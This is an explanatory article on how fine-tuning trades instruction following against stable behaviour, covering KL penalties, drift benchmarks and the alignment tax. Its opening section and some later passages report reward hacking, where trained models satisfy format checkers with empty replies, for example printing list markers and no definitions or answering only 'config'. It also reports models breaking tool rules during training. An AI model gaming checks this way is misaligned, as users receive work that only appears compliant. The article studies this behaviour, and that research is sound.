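# Responsiveness to instructions and stability of behaviour in fine-tuned language models

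## What is tuned and what should stay the same

Fine-tuning means training a language model further after it has learned to predict text. Developers use it to make a model answer questions, keep to a requested format or adopt a certain tone. The training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Because the rest of the model's behaviour depends on the same parameters, fine-tuning can also change behaviour that developers did not intend to change.

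Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that combined a request with one or more format constraints. A program rewarded each reply for the share of the constraints it met. One test prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before the training, the model defined all four terms but left out the marker. Afterwards, it wrote the marker four times, each followed by one of the terms, and defined none of them. The new reply passed the check, but a second language model, judging how well each reply answered the request, gave it 1 out of 10, compared with 5 for the old reply.

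Another prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model's explanation already passed the checker, and the judge scored it 7. After training, its whole reply was the word "config". Other groups have seen the same thing. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found that the median reply shrank from 114 words to 18 under a similar reward. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate model that answered a request for an acrostic by printing only the required initials.

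### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, supplies a convenient way to describe what happened. It treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible replies $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

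$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt sum to one, so training that makes one reply more likely must make others less likely. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt usually also changes the probabilities of replies to other prompts.

A language model is trained in several stages before it reaches users, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes them in detail. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This stage uses most of the compute, but the resulting model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

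Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on prompts paired with replies that people or other models wrote in advance. Only the tokens of the reply count towards the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Developers also use a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the parameters smaller. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

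Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the model reply with a judgement. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single score, learns to predict their choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores. The policy then produces replies of its own, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. Since the scores only approximate what people want, developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this stage began. The policy that training looks for is the one that maximises

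$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two policies, and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ sets how much that difference costs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the final number in a solution is right, whether a piece of code passes its tests, or whether a list uses the required marker. Lambert, who contributed to the work that coined the term, describes a simple cycle of sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the parameters towards the correct ones, and returning to the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times. Yoon and colleagues used RLVR and also included a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with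 $\beta$ at 0.001.

Developers can also change a model's replies without training, by using a system prompt. This is text placed before the user's first message and usually hidden from the user. It may include the date, or an instruction to write in the style of a pirate. Software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. In the notation above, the system prompt is part of $x$.

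### Responsiveness, stability and two kinds of drift

Responsiveness is how strongly a model's output changes to comply with an instruction. Yoon and colleagues separate a user's input into a request $x$ and constraints $c$. In these terms, a model is responsive if adding $c$ to $x$ changes its replies in the way $c$ specifies. A model whose replies change a lot, but not as requested, is erratic rather than responsive.

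Stability is how far behaviour that nobody meant to change stays the same through further training or a long conversation. Whether a model is stable therefore depends partly on what someone intended. A bare list of four musical terms fails a student who wanted definitions, but a developer building a tool that prints headings might have trained the model to produce exactly that. Measuring the model alone cannot show which behaviour was intended, so anyone who claims that a model is stable has to say which behaviour they expected to stay the same.

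Drift is an unintended change from a model's original behaviour. Researchers use the word for two phenomena with largely different mechanisms.

Drift across training happens when the parameters change. To observe it, one compares the reference model's responses to a prompt, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$, with the trained model's responses to the same prompt, $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$. The resulting changes in behaviour affect every later conversation until someone retrains the model or restores an older copy. The lost definitions in the opening example are drift of this kind.

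Drift within a conversation happens without any change to the parameters. Suppose a system prompt specifies formal English, and a user chats casually with the model for an hour. If the replies slide into slang, the policy is still the same function, but its input now includes an hour of casual talk. We now compare $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ with $\pi(\cdot \mid h, x)$, where $h$ is the conversation so far. Starting a new conversation removes $h$ and therefore the drift.

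It is also easier to find a baseline for drift during training than for drift during a conversation. During training, one can compare the model with a frozen copy. In a conversation, much of what accumulates in $h$ should change the replies, since users add facts, correct themselves and change the subject, so an observer must first separate legitimate adaptation from slippage. A penalty that keeps the parameters near the reference model does not directly prevent this slippage, because it applies only during training. Training may make a model more or less prone to slip during a long exchange, but evidence about one kind of drift is not a substitute for evidence about the other.

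### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of replies, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a prompt with only two possible replies. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after training the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. With the new policy first, the divergence is

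$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 \text{ nats}$$

With the old policy first, it is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

The measured size of a change depends on which of the two distributions comes first. Each version of the measure averages over the first distribution, so the two versions are sensitive to different events. The difference is clearer in more extreme cases.

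| Old probabilities | New probabilities | New policy first | Old policy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.685 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.685 | 2.76 |

In the middle row, the model has started giving a reply that it almost never gave before, and the divergence with the new policy first is large. In the last row, the model has almost stopped giving a reply that it used to give half the time, and the divergence with the old policy first is the large one instead.

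KL divergence is called forward when the fixed distribution comes first and reverse when the model under training comes first. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL. It heavily penalizes new outputs that the old model was unlikely to produce, but only lightly penalizes the loss of outputs that the old model used to produce. The direction matters for claims about forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one. Lambert reports a proposed law that predicts forgetting from the KL divergence with the old model first, so keeping the RLHF penalty small does not necessarily keep the divergence used in that law small.

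Direction also separates the training methods themselves. As Lambert shows, SFT amounts to minimising a forward KL, with the distribution of the training replies first. The RLHF objective amounts to minimising a reverse KL between the policy and an ideal policy of the form

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula makes the role of $\beta$ concrete. Return to the reference model with replies at 0.9 and 0.1, and let the rarer reply earn a reward of 1 and the commoner one nothing. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the rarer reply a probability of 0.23. With $\beta$ at about 0.455 it gives 0.5, the case computed above, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives more than 0.999. Real training runs stop short of the ideal, but a small $\beta$ clearly leaves the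 reward almost free to decide.

KL divergence is a limited measure of drift because it counts all movement away from the reference model, intended or not. A model that learned to use the "!?!?" marker and kept its definitions would also have moved. Drift is only the unintended part of the movement, and the total does not show how large that part is.

### The stability–plasticity dilemma

The tension is older than language models. Connections between neurons must change for an animal to learn, but the same changes can overwrite what it learned before. Neuroscientists called this the stability–plasticity dilemma. Researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that learn tasks one after another, found the same problem in artificial neural networks. A network trained for a long time on one task may lose much of its ability on earlier ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

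Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning belongs to this field, although few practitioners treat it that way. They define plasticity as progress on the current task's data, and stability as preserved or improved performance on past data. Developers ultimately want good performance on future data, which nobody has. Future data will probably resemble the present task in some respects and past data in others, and the dilemma comes from not knowing the proportions. Training for many consecutive steps on the current task alone is a bet that future data will look just like that task's data.

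Training fewer parameters does not reliably prevent forgetting. Riemer and colleagues found serious forgetting even with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, in their case less than 0.5% of the size of the model. These matrices offer little protection because, multiplied together, they can still shift every weight in the model. A KL penalty towards the original model gives more direct control, and raising its coefficient $\beta$ limits both forgetting and learning. However, Riemer and colleagues also found settings that sharply reduced forgetting without harming performance on the new task. Learning and retention are therefore in tension, but how much of one is lost to gain the other depends on the settings.

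The terms of the stability-plasticity dilemma do not map exactly onto responsiveness and stability as defined above. Plasticity is the capacity to learn from training, and it produces responsiveness only when the model is learning to follow instructions. Stability in continual learning usually means retained performance, so a model that got better at old tasks would count as stable even though its behaviour had changed. The dilemma also concerns learning, so it does not cover drift within a conversation.

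Researchers disagree about why models often become less stable as they become more responsive to instructions. Some argue that closer instruction following is itself the cause, because attention to the instruction takes attention away from the rest of the answer. Others attribute the instability to the training data and the reward, and expect it to shrink when developers choose them better. A third explanation is that pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, so the model tends to return to its earlier behaviour when later training disturbs what fine-tuning added. Some also compare the problem to feedback control, in which a correction that is too strong for the error makes a system overshoot or oscillate.

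## How responsiveness and drift are measured

Researchers test responsiveness by giving a model an instruction and checking whether the reply complies. To test drift, they also need a baseline, and research groups have chosen different ones, so two tests can give opposite results for the same model.

### Checking replies by program

IFEval, the most popular test of instruction following, uses 25 templates for constraints on a reply. Each template has a short Python function that checks whether a reply meets the constraint. Many templates contain a variable, such as the maximum number of sentences. Each prompt contains up to three constraints.

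By 2025 IFEval no longer separated strong models from weak ones, since even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates, and built a second test, IFBench, from 58 constraints that IFEval does not contain. They attached these constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, and the final test has 300 prompts. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question, and others involve counting, copying from the prompt or formatting.

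Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models, scored below 50 on IFBench. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but some of it arises because IFBench is harder, since Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints.

Both tests report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program removes the first or last line of the reply and some font markers before it checks again, so a reply that opens with "Here is your summary:" can still pass.

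A program can check only what someone has expressed in code. It can count sentences, but it can't easily test whether a reply is tactful. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints from real users are hard to check with a program, and that some of their own constraints may look contrived. The program also doesn't check whether the reply fulfils the request itself, which is why the bare list of four musical terms in Yoon and colleagues' experiment passed.

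A pass rate also doesn't measure how much an instruction changes a model's output. A model that always writes short replies will pass "at most 20 sentences" whether or not the prompt includes that limit. If 60% of a model's replies meet a limit without the instruction and 90% meet it with the instruction, only the 30-point difference can be attributed to the instruction. One version of IFBench comes closer to measuring this difference. It gives the model a request and an existing reply, then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint, so a researcher could run the same check on the original reply and the rewrite.

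### Judging whole replies

AlpacaEval judges whole replies, including content that the programs don't check. A language model acting as judge compares two replies to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from a fixed comparison model. The score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. A reply that contains the right markers but doesn't answer the prompt will usually lose.

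The AlpacaEval score reflects the judge's preferences but not the reasons for them. A model can win with a helpful answer that breaks the requested format, and any bias in the judge, such as a preference for long replies, affects the score. AlpacaEval and the program checks are therefore best used together, especially since training on constraints can raise one score and lower the other.

Pyatkin and colleagues also tried to measure both aspects on the same replies. They had GPT-4.1 rate how well each reply answered the prompt with the constraint removed, and compared these ratings with the program's results for four existing models. The two measures agreed most for Tülu 3 70B. The correlation was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and they interpreted this as a sign that the model prioritises the constraint over the request.

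A low rating can mean that the model neglected the request, but it can also mean that the constraint left little room for a good answer. One of their examples asks for a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best possible reply would read strangely to a judge who did not know the rule.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The most direct measure of drift across training is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Nobody can compute it exactly for long replies, because the sum runs over every possible reply, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10⁵⁰ replies of ten tokens.

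Researchers estimate the sum instead. They sample $N$ replies from the trained model, let both models compute the probability of each one, and average the difference in log-probability:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log \pi(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big], \qquad y_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

In the earlier example, training moved two replies from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each. Each draw of the first reply contributes ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.588, to the estimate's average, and each draw of the second contributes ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.609. The average over a large sample is close to the true value of 0.511 nats. But a sample of ten draws may contain the second reply only twice, which gives an estimate of −0.148, even though a KL divergence can never be negative. About one in eighteen samples of this size gives a negative estimate.

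Let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$. A common correction adds $\rho - 1$, which averages to zero but cancels much of the noise. Each sample then contributes $\rho - 1 - \ln \rho$, which is never negative. With this correction, the same unlucky sample of ten gives an estimate of 0.332.

The result still depends on the unit, the prompts and which model the replies are sampled from. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a drift of 0.01 nats per token amounts to 0.5 nats in a 50-token reply and 5 nats in a 500-token reply. A figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per reply. The prompts matter because a model may have drifted far on the training prompts and hardly at all on others, or the reverse. Detecting replies that the fine-tuned model has stopped giving requires sampling from the reference model instead, which estimates the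 divergence in the other direction.

### CapTrack

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) compares the two models' scores instead of their probabilities. Its suite combines 28 existing benchmarks into 52 metrics, which fall into three groups. The first covers what a model can do under ideal prompting, such as solving mathematics problems. The second covers what it does by default, including how much it writes and when it refuses. The third covers how reliably it follows instructions, keeps to a format and uses tools. A language model acts as the judge for 14 of the metrics.

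The suite expresses every result as a percentage change from the original model. A fall of less than 1% counts as no forgetting, and a fall of more than 20% counts as catastrophic. Testing broadly can reveal losses that a few tests would miss. For example, after training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model barely changed on a test of factual knowledge (up 0.4%) and on IFEval (up 0.7%), but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

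Across seven models and two domains, law and medicine, SFT caused much more of this drift than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. In a comparison under matched training conditions, the average loss was 12.66% with SFT and below 3% with DPO.

Some of the recorded losses may be what a developer wanted. SFT on legal data made Gemma models 39.3% less verbose, which might suit a law firm that prefers short answers. Thede and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to the developer to decide which changes are harmful. They also point out that the same drop in points is a smaller percentage loss for a model with a higher starting score. A fall from 90 to 86 counts as a minor loss of 4.4%, while a fall from 16 to 12 counts as a catastrophic one of 25%.

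To compare ways of limiting forgetting, Thede and colleagues reduce the results to two numbers. Stability is the average change in general capabilities relative to the original model. Plasticity is performance on the new domain relative to a model trained with ordinary SFT, which does not limit how far the model moves from the original. CapTrack counts instruction following under stability, as one of the abilities that training should preserve. Plasticity here means skill at legal tasks, so a high value does not show that the model has become more responsive.

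One experiment used LoRA, the method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a frozen matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and it limits how many independent directions the change can take. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8 the two added matrices together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of that number. At rank 32 they have 1.6%.

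Thede and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on legal data at ranks 8, 16 and 32, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. At every rank, a higher learning rate improved plasticity and reduced stability. Raising the rank at a fixed learning rate did the same. In model merging, which blends the weights of the tuned model with those of the original, giving the tuned model a larger share also had this effect.

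This is good evidence that stronger training of the same kind increases both learning and forgetting. It is weaker evidence that the two must rise together under every method, because learning rate and rank both control the strength of training, and the learning-rate sweep covers only one model and one domain. Riemer and colleagues also found settings that reduced forgetting without worsening performance on the new task, which is evidence against such a general rule.

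### Probing a conversation

None of these methods applies to drift within a conversation, where the weights stay fixed. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that later work has built on.

1. Two copies of the same chatbot receive different system prompts. One copy plays the user and the other is the agent under test. The agent's prompt might be "Always reply in French."
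2. The simulated user opens with a random question, for instance about celebrity culture, and the two copies talk for eight rounds.
3. The experimenters return to each round and replace the user's message with a fixed probe, such as a question about what to do in London as a tourist. The agent answers with the conversation up to that point as its context.
4. A short program gives the answer a score between 0 and 1. In this example the score is the probability that the text is French, according to a language-detection library.

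The probe answers never enter the conversation, so a probe at round three cannot affect round four. Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to memorise. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts.

LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less over the eight rounds and gradually began to follow the simulated user's prompt instead. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt more consistently, but its score still fell by 10%.

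Li and colleagues proposed that attention causes the drift. When a language model produces a token, components called attention heads assign a weight to every earlier token, and each head's weights sum to one. As the conversation grows, the system prompt shares this total with more tokens. If the weights were uniform, the share of a 100-token prompt would fall smoothly from half at 200 tokens in total to a tenth at 1,000.

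In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, tracked over 12 conversations, the share of attention going to the prompt stayed nearly level while the agent was writing and dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues used a simplified mathematical model of attention to show why this could happen. In it, text that the language model generates from its prompt stays within roughly the same narrow region of the internal space as the prompt, while text from someone else widens that region.

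They call this a hypothesis, since their data show only that attention and obedience decline together. To explore it further, they compared three remedies on LLaMA2-chat-70B:

- System prompt repetition inserts the prompt again before some of the user's messages. The experimenter sets how often.
- Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities.
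- Split-softmax, their own method, raises the prompt's share of attention to a power $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the remaining tokens shrink from 96% to 80%.

Any of these remedies can disturb the rest of a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore varied the strength of each one and plotted the average probe score against the drop in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the questions asked mid-conversation. For all three remedies, more stability came with a lower MMLU score. For a given drop, split-softmax gave at least as much stability as the other two. At settings with similar drops, guidance worked very well in the first round but became less effective later, repetition did best in late rounds, and split-softmax did best in early ones.

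The success of split-softmax is consistent with the attention hypothesis but does not prove it, because more attention to the prompt could help even if something else had weakened the prompt's influence. The comparison also used only five system prompts, one of each kind. These results all describe models from 2023 and are best treated as historical, but the technique of probing a copy of the conversation is still used.

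### Long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied it to real work in *CONTEXTECHO*. They collected 57 sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, two tools in which a language model edits files and runs commands for a programmer. The longest session contains 2,484 user messages. At chosen points they copied the context, added a question unrelated to the work, recorded the answer and discarded the copy.

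The test measures whether the model keeps its default manner, and especially whether it keeps describing itself as an assistant without personal preferences. The model had no special instruction to forget. Asked for a favourite programming language, a model might answer that it has none, or it might choose Python and explain why. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (the assistant manner was gone) to 3 (it was fully intact).

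The control is the main advance on the earlier protocol. Ding and colleagues asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. They define the drift gap as the score after filler minus the score after real work. If a long context merely makes a model worse at everything, both scores fall and the gap stays small.

They tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 1,242 user messages. For the 22 models measured at all 12 points, the average gap on the main set of five questions ranged from −0.15 (Command R7B) to +0.83 (Claude Haiku 4.5). Command R7B's negative value means its manner was slightly more assistant-like after real work. Another model, measured at a single point, reached +1.00. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

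The drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary, made almost no difference. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect to the real history, so the general character of coding work seems to matter more than the specific events in a session. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that the opening instruction simply loses a little influence each round, although the two studies measured different behaviour.

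The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Over all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was +0.165 with the main judge. When five judge models scored the answers, their averages differed even in sign. The ranking of models varied less. Some checks needed no judge. In one, a prompt asked for a single command with no introduction. After the real session, four Anthropic models broke this format more often, and several models from other companies kept to it but wrote much longer replies. Another caveat is that a Claude model had produced the session, so most of the 23 models were continuing another model's transcript.

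### Measuring distance in meaning

A judge needs a description of the right behaviour. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, avoid this by comparing a model with itself. They give it a persona, ask about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation starts, and repeat the questions later. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each answer into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The drift at turn $t$ is

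$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

where $A^{(0)}$ is the first answer, $A^{(t)}$ the later one and $E$ the embedding. Identical answers give zero.

When two models converse, software gives each one the history of the conversation. Luo and Laban used the measure to test the effect of labelling each past message in that history as the model's own or its partner's. For GPT-4o-mini, drift fell by between 0.024 and 0.042, depending on the question. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because there is no set distance at which a persona counts as lost.

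Human annotators also looked for conversations in which one model had taken over its partner's role. They found this in 82% of conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini with the usual history format and in none with the new labels, though a judge model still flagged 7.2% of the relabelled conversations.

The distance also counts changes that make sense. If a persona begins the conversation worried about money and receives good advice, a calmer answer at the end raises the drift score.

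### When the measures disagree

The baseline largely determines what counts as stable under each measure.

| Measure | Baseline | A model counts as stable if |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval before and after training | The original model's pass rate | It meets as many constraints as before |
| KL divergence | The reference model's probabilities | It gives the same replies about as often |
| CapTrack | The original model's scores | Its scores on general tasks do not fall |
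| Li and colleagues | The system prompt | Its later answers still obey the prompt |
| ContextEcho | The same model after filler text | Real work affects its manner no more than filler does |
| SPASM | Its own answers before the conversation | Its answers keep their meaning |

KL divergence and task scores can give conflicting results in either direction. Suppose training makes a model open half its replies with "Sure", up from one in a thousand. This harmless habit alone produces a KL divergence of 2.76 nats. Suppose instead that the probability of a dangerous reply to some prompt rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The divergence is only 0.036 nats, and a benchmark that samples one reply per question will probably miss the change too.

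Measures of drift within a conversation can disagree. A model that keeps replying in French throughout a long coding session but starts to express personal tastes would pass the test of Li and colleagues and show drift in ContextEcho. If length alone weakened its French, it would do worse on the test of Li and colleagues but show no drift in ContextEcho, because the filler control removes the effect of length. If the model switched to English while giving the same advice about London, the French test would record a complete failure, but SPASM's distance might barely change because many embedding models place translations close together.

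A model that ignored its persona from the start would also appear perfectly stable under SPASM, since its first and last answers would match. Comparing later answers with earlier ones does not measure whether the earlier ones were right.

All three conversation tests rely on direct questions, which may hide drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models can keep answering in line with their persona when asked about it, while their spontaneous behaviour moves away from it. Its own experiment therefore used observation. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. Every four turns, judge models that had not seen the persona rated the student's latest messages on an 18-item clinical scale. Repeating the full persona during the conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35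 to 38%, but no method eliminated it.

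## The view that closer instruction following has a price

Many researchers see drift across training as an unwanted consequence of making a model more responsive. They argue that all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so training that strongly changes one behaviour also changes others.

### Why one behaviour moves another

The argument can be put more exactly. Let $A$ be a model's score for following constraints and $B$ its score for some other ability. Each score has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that score fastest. If training moves the weights by a small step $\eta$ along the gradient of $A$, the other score changes by approximately

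$$\Delta B \approx \eta \; g_A \cdot g_B$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the product is zero and $B$ doesn't change, but if they point partly in opposite directions, $B$ falls. Exact right angles are unlikely, so almost every step has some side effect on $B$. When earlier training has already brought $B$ close to its best value, most changes to the model lower it, so the side effects are more often bad than good.

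How much improving $A$ harms $B$ depends on the angle between their gradients, $g_A$ and $g_B$. Suppose a model has just two weights, with $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-0.2, 1)$. A step of 0.1 along $g_A$ lowers $B$ by 0.02. A developer could remove the part of the step that harms $B$ and still keep 96% of the progress on $A$. With $g_B = (-1, 1)$, the same correction would keep only 50%. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a correction of this kind for safety training.

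Real models have billions of weights, so training can move them in many more directions. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) also attributes the trade-off to competition for parameters, but it locates the conflict in some of the model's attention heads and trains only the heads with little conflict. If that works generally, sharing weights makes side effects likely but doesn't determine how large they are.

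Developers have met these side effects while training for other skills. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that carry out software-engineering tasks under rules in the system prompt, such as limits on which tools to use. Without specific training on such rules, the models tended to stop following them during reinforcement learning. On more than half of the tasks, the model earned no reward because it broke a rule before its code was evaluated. Here training damaged instruction following, so the argument applies to hard training on any behaviour, not just on following instructions. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that has a separate stage of reinforcement learning for instruction following after the coding stage. This stage uses 14,000 prompts with checkable constraints.

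*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a Qwen model to put less emphasis on power as a value. At six checkpoints during training, it compared the gain on that target with the overall side effects on the model's other values. The points formed an orderly path instead of a random scatter, as one would expect if the side effects were a systematic response to training. But SFT and DPO followed different paths, so the side effects also depended on the training method.

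### What the penalised objective implies

The RLHF objective, written $J(\pi)$ here, puts an explicit price on movement, because it subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the expected reward. The ideal policy $\pi_\star$ multiplies each reply's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by the total, $Z(x)$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. Rearranging the formula for $\pi_\star$ gives the reward as $r = \beta \ln(\pi_\star Z / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. When this replaces $r$ in the objective, the terms with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

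$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\star) + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\star$, so $\pi_\star$ is the unique best policy.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control problems by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that fine-tuning researchers largely rediscovered it.

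In the earlier example, one reply had a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and the other had a probability of 0.9 and no reward. Here, the first reply complies with an instruction, and the second is an ordinary reply that ignores it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the compliant reply's weight is 0.1 × e², or 0.739, while the ordinary reply's weight stays at 0.9. Dividing 0.739 by the total of 1.639 gives the compliant reply a probability of 0.45.

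| β | Factor for the compliant reply | Compliant reply | Ordinary reply | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.96 |

More compliance always moves the policy further from the reference model, and each extra percentage point adds more distance than the last. At the solution, the distance grows at a rate of $1/\beta$ nats per unit of probability on the compliant reply, so an extra percentage point adds about 0.01 nats at $\beta = 1$ and 0.05 nats at $\beta = 0.2$. In this example the distance can reach at most 2.30 nats, when the model always complies.

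Moving away from the original model does not necessarily make its answers worse, but a small change to the example shows how it can. Suppose that the ordinary reply answers the question well, and that the compliant probability of 0.1 is split between a good answer, at 0.02, and an empty one, at 0.08. Both compliant replies receive a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves their ratio. At $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of the good compliant answer rises to 0.19 and that of the empty one to 0.75. The total probability of a good answer falls from 0.92 to 0.25.

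These numbers are invented, but the ratio is plausible for a difficult constraint. A model asked for a summary whose words begin with successive letters of the alphabet can probably produce few replies that are both compliant and good. One could object that the reward should distinguish the good answer from the empty one. This objection is central to the rival view that the data and the reward cause the damage.

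The formula does not explain why training would damage behaviour on other prompts. It treats each prompt separately, and when every reply to a prompt earns the same reward, the best policy for that prompt is the reference policy. The claim that closer instruction following weakens unrelated abilities therefore depends on the argument about shared weights, and experiments are needed to measure the loss.

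### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 first on replies written by people and then with RLHF, and called the result InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the replies of the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. It also met explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3.

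RLHF also lowered the model's scores on several public tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines this tax as a model's average score on general tests before the training minus its average score afterwards. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, which were given a few solved examples in each prompt.

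| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
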